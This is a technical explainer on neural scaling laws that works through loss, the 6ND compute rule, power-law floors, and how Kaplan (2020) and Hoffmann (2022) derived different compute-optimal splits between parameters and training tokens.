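# Neural scaling laws and the compute-optimal split between model parameters and training data

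## What does a scaling law measure, and what is divided when a training budget is allocated?

A neural scaling law is an equation that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of data it learns from, and the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Researchers train many small networks, fit a curve to their performance, and extend the curve to a network too expensive to train more than once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as an empirical regularity that is useful only while the architecture, data mixture and training method stay comparable from run to run.

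Much of the interest in these curves comes from having to choose, with a fixed amount of computing time, between training a large network on a little text and training a smaller network on more. Two papers measured the same kind of loss and divided the same kind of budget but reached different conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most of any extra computation should go into a larger network. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that network size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

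### Loss

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the text is "the keys are on the" and the next token is "table". If the model gave "table" a probability of 1/4, its penalty is −ln(1/4), or 1.39 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The penalty would be 0.69 nats for a probability of 1/2 and 4.61 nats for a probability of 1/100. How the model spread the remaining probability over wrong tokens does not affect the penalty.

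The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of this penalty over many tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(\text{true token}_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would have given a loss of about 10.8. A model that always narrowed the next token to four equally likely candidates would have a loss of 1.39. Loss depends on how the text is split into tokens, so losses from studies with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

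No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. If "table" and "counter" really were equally common after those words, a perfect predictor would give each a probability of 1/2 and still have a loss of 0.69 nats. Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the text and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret the floor under a fitted scaling curve, called the irreducible loss, E, as an estimate of the entropy, and the height above the floor as an estimate of the divergence. E also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on the fact that extra context never makes the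 next token less predictable on average, and on the hypothesis that the remaining entropy falls as a power law in the length of the context.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A short formula relates N, D and C for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models.

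Almost all the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs holds a million parameters, and to process one token it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes 2 operations per parameter per token, or 2N for the whole network. This is the forward pass, and it produces the prediction. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the penalty shrinks. At each layer it needs two quantities: how the loss responds to the layer's parameters, which determines the update, and how the loss responds to the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. Each of these takes another matrix multiplication of the same size. The backward pass therefore costs 4N per token, as the derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online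 textbook, sets out. Over D tokens the total is

$$C \approx (2N + 4N)\,D = 6ND$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes C = 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 33 hours.

The 6ND rule is accurate enough for most purposes. For six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that an itemised count of training compute came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule leaves out the compute used for attention, which compares each token with the others in its context and takes more compute as the context gets longer. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention uses more compute than the rest of the network once the context is longer than about eight times the network's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model. For mixture-of-experts models,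 which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, N has to be the number of parameters active for a given token.

Researchers do not all count parameters the same way. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found 15 that did not describe how they had counted parameters or FLOPs.

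### Power laws and the floor beneath them

The simplest scaling law is a power law. If x stands for parameters, tokens or compute, and k is a constant,

$$L = k\,x^{-\alpha} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln L = \ln k - \alpha \ln x$$

The second form is the equation of a straight line. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, a power law is a line that slopes downward, and its steepness is the scaling exponent α.

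Exponents for language are small: Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by a little over 3%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Because the loss falls so slowly, a poor choice of model size can waste a large part of a compute budget while raising the loss by an amount that looks minor on the plot.

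Power laws of this kind were known before 2020. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, and found power laws in all four. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but their word-level language models had exponents near 0.066. Changing the architecture lowered the error without making it fall faster as data grew. With very little data a model does no better than guessing, and with enough data the curve should flatten as it nears an irreducible error, though none of their real applications had reached that point. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, then combined model size and data size in one equation that included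 an irreducible error. They fitted it to image classifiers with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the full data, and predicted the error of the larger ones to within 4.5% on average.

Adding a floor changes the picture more than one might expect:

$$L = E + k\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Only the part of the loss above the floor E follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss follows a curve, so fitting a straight line to it gives the wrong slope. Take two invented runs, the second with 100 times the compute of the first, and losses of 3.00 and 2.38. A power law without a floor fits both points with an exponent of 0.05, and one with a floor of 1.5 fits them with an exponent of 0.115. Halfway between the runs, the two curves differ by less than 1%, which ordinary noise could hide. At 10,000 times the compute of the larger run, the curve without a floor predicts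 a loss of 1.50 and the curve with a floor predicts 1.81. With enough compute, the curve without a floor falls below any floor the text might have. An error of this size in the exponent is realistic, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

Nobody can measure the floor for natural language directly. Henighan and colleagues could fit one for small images, but wrote in 2020 that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate for text. Later studies do fit a value, but it remains uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) still treats the floor as unknown and repeats part of its analysis under four assumed values. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs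 for models of text and images, reports that the fitted exponents and any predicted point at which one design overtakes the other are sensitive to the assumed floor.

The power-law shape itself is better supported, at least within the range of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves that level off at a floor, and for loss against data the power law had a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller in every case they studied. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data the curve can be trusted. Further training can still be useful when the loss is close to its floor. When Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size after the original loss had nearly levelled off.

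### The allocation problem

Since C = 6ND, a budget fixes the product of parameters and tokens. Doubling one means halving the other. The allocation problem is to find, among all the pairs that cost the same, the pair with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{N,\,D}\; L(N, D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 6ND = C$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues had already written down its mirror image, the smallest product of model size and data size that reaches a given error.

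To solve it one needs a formula for L in both variables. Hoffmann and colleagues used a sum of three terms,

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having seen too little data. Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Put into the formula for the budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs worked out above, they give the following losses.

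| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 trillion | 200,000 | 1.69 | 0.15 | 3.53 |
| 100 million | 200 billion | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.75 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 2.87 |
| 100 billion | 200 million | 0.002 | 0.07 | 1.95 | 3.71 |

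These values are calculated from a fitted curve, not measured, and the outermost rows lie well outside the range of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. In the top row, the network is too small to capture what could be learned from the text, so nearly all of its two trillion tokens are wasted. In the bottom row, the network is large enough but is trained on far too little text. By the same formula, a well-balanced run could match either of these losses with less than a hundredth of the compute. The last column forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. A curve like this, in which every run uses the same compute, is called an IsoFLOP curve.

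At the bottom of the valley a simple condition holds. As *Skaling* (2026) puts it, 1% more parameters and 1% more data change the loss by the same amount there. If they did not, one could take 1% from the less useful resource, spend it on the other, and lower the loss at no extra cost. For the three-term formula the condition is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In the top row, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by about 0.0058, but 1% more data would lower it by only about 0.0004, so the split is far from balanced. In the middle row the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.0012 and 0.0015. The best split depends on the fitted exponents and constants, so an error in them shifts the estimated optimum.

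### Experience and preferences in place of text

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by acting. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is its written output. One step of experience is a transition, which consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that follows. T is the number of transitions collected, the nearest counterpart of D, and the return is the total reward over one episode, such as a single game. A preference label records which of two outputs someone judged better, and M is the number of such labels. These kinds of data differ from text in ways that affect the allocation problem. A body of text exists before training starts and stays the same whichever model is trained on it, whereas an agent usually produces its own transitions, so a better policy reaches different situations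 and collects different data. Producing each transition also takes simulator time or hours on a robot, and each human label takes a person's attention; 6ND includes none of that. The measures of success differ too. Instead of cross-entropy, an agent may be judged by its return or by an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess, and a language model by the score that a second network gives its answers. Li and colleagues found both Elo ratings and such scores among the few reinforcement-learning studies in their survey. Neither has a floor that information theory can interpret as entropy, and neither has to follow a power law.

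## What did Kaplan and colleagues find, and why did they favour very large models?

### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained their networks on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that scored at least three points. It contains 22.9 billion tokens, and they held back 660 million of these for testing. The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

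Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters, calculated from a batch of text. The usual batch held about 524,000 tokens, so a full run processed about 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes through WebText2.

For a given number of parameters, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. N can therefore serve as a single measure of size, but only if it excludes the embedding parameters. When they were included, depth seemed to matter a good deal and the trend was less clear. Architecture still mattered. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on the early tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

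### Laws for parameters, data and compute

When only one resource limited the loss, a power law fitted well:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

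For L(N), they trained each network until its loss had nearly stopped falling. For L(D), they trained one network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2 and stopped when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. For L(C), they used the best network size at each compute budget, after correcting for batch size. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20%, and ten times the compute by 11%. The reduction from compute is smaller because the extra compute has to be split between a larger network and more data. None of the formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. The researchers knew that the curves had to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

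A joint law covers the case where parameters and data are both scarce:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The fitted exponents were α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and leaves a power law in N, while unlimited parameters leave a power law in D. D is the number of distinct tokens in the training set, which training may go through many times. The law therefore describes overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of a small training set and does worse on new text. It fitted well except on the smallest set, where a full pass through the data took only 40 steps.

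### Loss during training

The split between parameters and tokens comes from a different equation, which describes how the loss falls as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to runs with ample data, and later researchers borrowed its form for reinforcement-learning agents:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{6.5\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2{,}100}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

S is the number of training steps, adjusted to what a run with very large batches would need. The first term is the loss a network of size N would reach if training never stopped, and the second is the loss added by stopping early. The exponents are α_N = 0.077 and α_S = 0.76, and the numerators are the constants N_c and S_c. The fit uses the same α_S and S_c for networks of every size.

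Putting numbers into this equation shows why larger networks reached a lower loss with the same compute. After 100,000 steps, a network with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.86, only 0.05 above its limit. With the same batch size, a network with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute in 10,000 steps. Its loss is then 2.65, even though it is still 0.31 above its own limit.

### The critical batch size

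Compute also depends on the size of the batch, because the number of tokens processed is the batch size times the number of steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, had worked out how batch size trades steps against data. Each step relies on a gradient, an estimate of how the loss responds to each parameter, averaged over the batch. In a small batch this estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed. In a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, so doubling the batch makes each step cost twice as much for almost no gain. They fitted the trade-off with a simple curve:

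$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1 \qquad\qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

S and D are the numbers of steps and tokens a run takes to reach a chosen loss. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach it, which requires very large batches, and D_min is the fewest tokens, which requires small ones. A run at the critical batch size, B_crit, takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. With batches a tenth of that size, it would take only 1.1 times the minimum tokens but 11 times the minimum steps.

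Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for two sizes of transformer and found that it seemed to depend only on the loss:

$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{2\times10^{8}\ \text{tokens}}{L^{1/\alpha_B}}, \qquad \alpha_B \approx 0.21$$

At a loss of 3, the formula gives about 1.1 million tokens, and this figure roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. Kaplan and colleagues trained nearly all their models with one batch size, so they used the formula to estimate how much compute each run would have needed at a more efficient batch size.

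### From learning curves to the split

Suppose that every run uses the critical batch size, so that C = 6N × B_crit × S. With C fixed, a larger network gets fewer steps. The loss is lowest where the gain from a little more size exactly offsets the harm from fewer steps:

$$\alpha_N\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} = \alpha_S\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

With the fitted exponents, an efficient run stops when its loss is about 10% above what the network would reach at convergence. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with the more usual practice of training to within about 2% of that limit. To reach the same loss, the efficient run needs 2.7 times as many parameters but less than a seventh of the steps and 65% less compute.

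Since the two terms of the loss keep a fixed ratio along the best path, each is proportional to the total loss. N, S and B_crit can then all be written as powers of L:

$$N \propto L^{-1/\alpha_N} \qquad S \propto L^{-1/\alpha_S} \qquad B_{\text{crit}} \propto L^{-1/\alpha_B}$$

Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so the exponents add up. The exponent for the best network size is the parameters' share of the sum:

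$$N \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad p = \frac{1/\alpha_N}{1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_B + 1/\alpha_S} = \frac{12.99}{12.99 + 4.76 + 1.32} \approx 0.68$$

Parameters take most of the budget because the loss responds weakly to them. By these figures, lowering the loss by 10% takes 3.9 times the parameters, but only 1.65 times the batch size and 1.15 times the steps.

The researchers also measured the best network size directly, by finding which network had the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best parameter count, N, grew as compute, C, to the power 0.73. The number of training tokens, D, therefore grows as C to the power 0.27, because N times D is proportional to C.

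| Quantity | Exponent from the formula | Exponent reported from measurements | Growth for ten times the compute, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| Tokens (D) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.9 times |
| of which batch size | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| of which steps | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.07 times |

The agreement is looser than the paper suggests. The main text gives a predicted exponent of 0.71, based on a compute exponent of 0.054. The appendix gives the compute exponent as 0.052, the value the rounded constants produce, which lowers the prediction to 0.68. With an exponent of either 0.68 or 0.73, most of the extra compute goes into a larger network. A thousandfold increase in compute makes the best network 110 times larger if the exponent is 0.68 and 155 times larger if it is 0.73.

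Under this rule, the number of tokens per parameter falls quickly as the compute budget grows. For a budget of one petaflop/s-day, the paper's fitted constants give an optimum of 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, or about 15 tokens per parameter. For a thousand petaflop/s-days, the optimum is about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter. The size doesn't have to be exact, though, because a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

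### How well the batch-size law has held up

Most of the growth in tokens comes from larger batches, so the split depends heavily on the formula for the critical batch size. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they were not especially confident in this formula far outside the range of losses they had explored. Later measurements suggest that model size has little direct effect on the critical batch size, which is consistent with the formula, but they also show that the number of training tokens predicts it better than the loss does.

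Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varying parameters and tokens separately. When they fixed the amount of data, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087. The larger networks reached lower losses, so under the 2020 formula their critical batch sizes should have been clearly larger. The critical batch size did rise with the amount of training data when they fixed the network at 302 million parameters. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that critical batch size follows a power law in tokens, and they report that its link with loss holds only when model size or tokens per parameter stays the same.

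Another problem is that the trade-off curve itself implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, as Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*. With AdamW, the optimiser common in language-model training, the best batch size actually grows with the number of tokens. Bergsma and colleagues still found that the curve fitted their runs fairly well except at very small batches.

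Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested the gradient noise scale, which measures how much gradients differ between examples. McCandlish and colleagues had proposed it as a way to estimate the critical batch size with less compute than measuring it directly. On two models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues used direct measurements of the critical batch size in their later analyses, so this result does not undermine the 2020 split.

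Results from other kinds of data supported the 0.73 exponent. Henighan and colleagues measured exponents between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, video and mathematics problems, and had not expected them to be so similar. But their team overlapped heavily with Kaplan's and used much the same methods, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the two studies didn't share an error.

### Two rules for the amount of data

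The 2020 paper contains two rules for how data should grow with model size, and they answer different questions. One is about overfitting. Repeated runs of the same network differed in loss by about 0.02, and to keep the damage from a limited training set below that level, the joint law gives

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}$$

where D again means distinct tokens and the network trains until it stops improving. A network eight times larger needs about 4.7 times as much text. The exponent 0.74 is the ratio of 0.076 to 0.103 from the joint fit; the separate laws for parameters and data would have given 0.80.

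The other rule gives the number of tokens to process when compute is the limit and training stops early. If N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, then D grows as N^0.37, so a network eight times larger is trained on only about 2.2 times as many tokens.

For a network of 1 billion parameters, the rule for avoiding overfitting gives 23 billion tokens, roughly in line with the 18 billion from the rule for efficient training. At 100 billion parameters, the first rule gives about 690 billion tokens and the second about 100 billion. Quoting "N^0.74" as the compute-optimal rule therefore makes it seem that the 2020 recommendation called for much more data than it did.

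### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the slow growth of data leads to a contradiction between their scaling laws. Under efficient training, D grows roughly as C^0.27. According to L(D), data-limited loss falls as D^(−0.095), so it can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). But L(C) falls as C^(−0.050), so with enough compute it predicts a lower loss than L(D) allows for the amount of text used.

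The two curves cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. The researchers put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. At least one of the laws must fail by that point. The researchers conjectured that the crossing might be where a network has learned all it reliably can from text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

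Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing for small images and offered a different explanation. Larger networks learn more from a single pass through the data. As networks grow, they might eventually learn as much from one pass as from many, and the compute curve would then bend to follow L(D). If so, the best split changes with scale, and the overfitting trends might eventually determine it, so that each increase in model size would require much more data.

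### Three hundred billion tokens

The 2020 split influenced some of the largest language models of the next two years, before other researchers found errors in it. The best known is GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cites the scaling analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. The version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters and 2 trillion training tokens.

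They trained eight sizes of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, had 2,400 tokens per parameter, and the largest had 1.7. They could have trained on more text, since they had collected about 500 billion tokens and used less than half of the largest source, although they repeated some smaller, higher-quality sources up to 3.4 times.

Training the full GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a third of the compute at which the scaling laws were predicted to contradict each other. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 favoured size over data less strongly than the 2020 rule recommended. By the rule's fitted constants, the same compute would have suited a network roughly two to three times as large, trained on half the tokens or fewer.

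Other developers settled on similar amounts of text, as a list compiled by Hoffmann and colleagues shows:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
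| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing the number of training tokens with compute, but so slowly that over this range their rule differed little from keeping the number fixed. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the rule, it would have been trained on about 30% more tokens than GPT-3, but its developers used 10% fewer.

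## How did Hoffmann and colleagues find the compute-optimal split?

### Training runs that end when their schedule ends

Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They produced these models by training the 50 architectures listed in the paper for several different lengths. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

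The runs also differed from Kaplan's in how they handled the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Large updates make fast progress early in training, and small ones let the network settle at the end, so developers lower the learning rate during a run, often along a cosine curve that starts flat, steepens and flattens out again. In these runs it fell to a tenth of its peak. If a run stops halfway down the curve, its learning rate is still high and its loss is worse than if the schedule had been planned to end there. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

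The team therefore matched the schedule to the length of each run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, and Hoffmann's team thought this partly explained the different results. Matching the schedule takes more compute, because comparing 10 billion and 20 billion tokens fairly requires two separate runs instead of two readings from one long run.

Each run made less than one full pass over the training text, so every batch was new to the network. The team could therefore use the training loss, smoothed to remove noise, as an estimate of the loss on unseen text.

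They then estimated the best split in three ways.

### The lower edge of the training curves

Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks of various sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times each, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute used so far. When all the curves are plotted together, their lower edge shows the lowest loss that any run reached for each amount of compute. Small networks form this edge at low compute, and larger ones form it as compute grows.

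The team read this edge at 1,500 levels of compute, noting each time which network was on it and how many tokens that network had processed. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes gave

$$N \propto C^{0.50} \qquad D \propto C^{0.50}$$

Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, a far more even split than Kaplan's.

Every point on the lower edge of the training curves came from the last 15% of a run. It therefore mattered little that most points on a curve come from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still too high for a fair reading of the loss.

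### IsoFLOP curves

A more direct method is to fix the compute and vary the model size. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on enough tokens to use up the budget. They used only the final loss of each run. At each budget, this loss fell and then rose as model size increased, like the calculated losses in the table of five splits above.

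Trained sizes rarely fall exactly at the bottom of the valley, so the team fitted a parabola to each curve, using the logarithm of model size:

$$L \approx p\,(\ln N)^2 + q \ln N + r \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad \ln N = -\frac{q}{2p}$$

This gave the best model size for each of nine budgets. Power laws fitted to those nine points had exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. The main runs used MassiveText, DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The split was also nearly equal on two other datasets, each tested at four budgets. The parameter exponent was 0.50 for C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub.

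The isoFLOP method became very popular, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. They also show that it can give the wrong answer even with noise-free data. The true valley is a parabola only near its lowest point. If loss falls at different rates with parameters and with data, one side of the valley is steeper, which shifts the minimum of the fitted parabola away from the true minimum. In their simulations with the exponents from the 2022 paper, this understated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when model sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times. With one exponent three times the other, the error reached 23%.

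Lopsided loss curves shift every estimated minimum by the same factor, so they leave the scaling exponent unchanged. Poorly centred experiments can change it. Researchers have to guess where the minimum lies before they choose which model sizes to train, and if their guesses get worse as compute budgets grow, the exponent will be wrong. Czech and colleagues see signs of this drift in the published 2022 curves, but they do not quantify the error it caused there.

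### A formula for the loss

The remaining method fits the three-term formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses from both sets of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues based the formula on a standard way of dividing up prediction error. The parameter penalty, A/N^α, is the extra loss that even the best possible network with N parameters would have. The data penalty, B/D^β, is the further loss from training that network for a limited number of steps on limited text. Theory for simpler cases suggested that both exponents would be about 1/2. The fitted values were well below that, at α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so real language models gain less from each doubling of parameters or data than the theory suggested.

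To find the five constants, they minimised

$$\sum_{i} \text{Huber}_{\delta}\!\left(\ln \hat{L}(N_i, D_i) - \ln L_i\right), \qquad \delta = 10^{-3}$$

Here L̂ is the loss the formula predicts for run i and L_i is the loss the team measured. The Huber function squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. With this δ, any error above about 0.1% of the loss counts as large. The team found that with a higher δ, the formula fit the low-compute runs too closely and predicted the high-compute runs badly.

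A search for the best constants can get stuck at a set that is better than nearby sets but not the best overall. The team therefore started the search from each of 4,500 combinations on a grid and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how such curves are estimated, describes this procedure as still widely used.

### Solving for the best split

With a formula for the loss, the best split follows from calculus. The budget fixes D = C/(6N), and substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

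$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta}$$

The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\alpha A\,N^{-\alpha-1} + \beta B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Multiplying by N and collecting its powers on one side gives

$$N^{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta}$$

Taking the root gives the best number of parameters, and dividing C/6 by it gives the best number of tokens:

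$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The curve has only one minimum because it bends upward everywhere when plotted against ln N. Hoffmann and colleagues report exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

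In the solution, N grows as a power of compute with β, the data exponent, in the numerator, while the power for D has α, the parameter exponent. As Zhao points out, the resource whose penalty falls more slowly therefore receives more of the added compute. If parameters and tokens grew at the same rate, the slower-falling penalty would soon make up most of the remaining loss, and reducing it would then be the best use of further compute.

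The balance condition given earlier fixes the ratio of the two penalties, so as the budget grows, both have to shrink by the same factor. With the published exponents, halving the parameter penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or 12, times the tokens. Doing both takes 91 times the compute, with slightly more of the growth going into data. If the exponents were 0.5 for parameters and 0.25 for data, the split would be much less even, and the best use of a thousand times the compute would be 10 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens.

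The same algebra shows how quickly the loss can fall when every budget is split in the best way:

$$L_{\text{opt}} - E \;\propto\; C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \approx C^{-0.15}$$

Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

### How well the three estimates agree

The three methods gave similar exponents, all far from Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues used each method to estimate the best model for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model.

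| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size for Gopher's budget | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Three-term formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion (calculated from 6ND) |

All three sizes are less than a quarter of Gopher's. The agreement is reassuring, but the methods are not independent. They use the same architecture and the same way of setting the learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the three-term formula to the runs used in the other two methods, so an error common to all the runs would affect every row.

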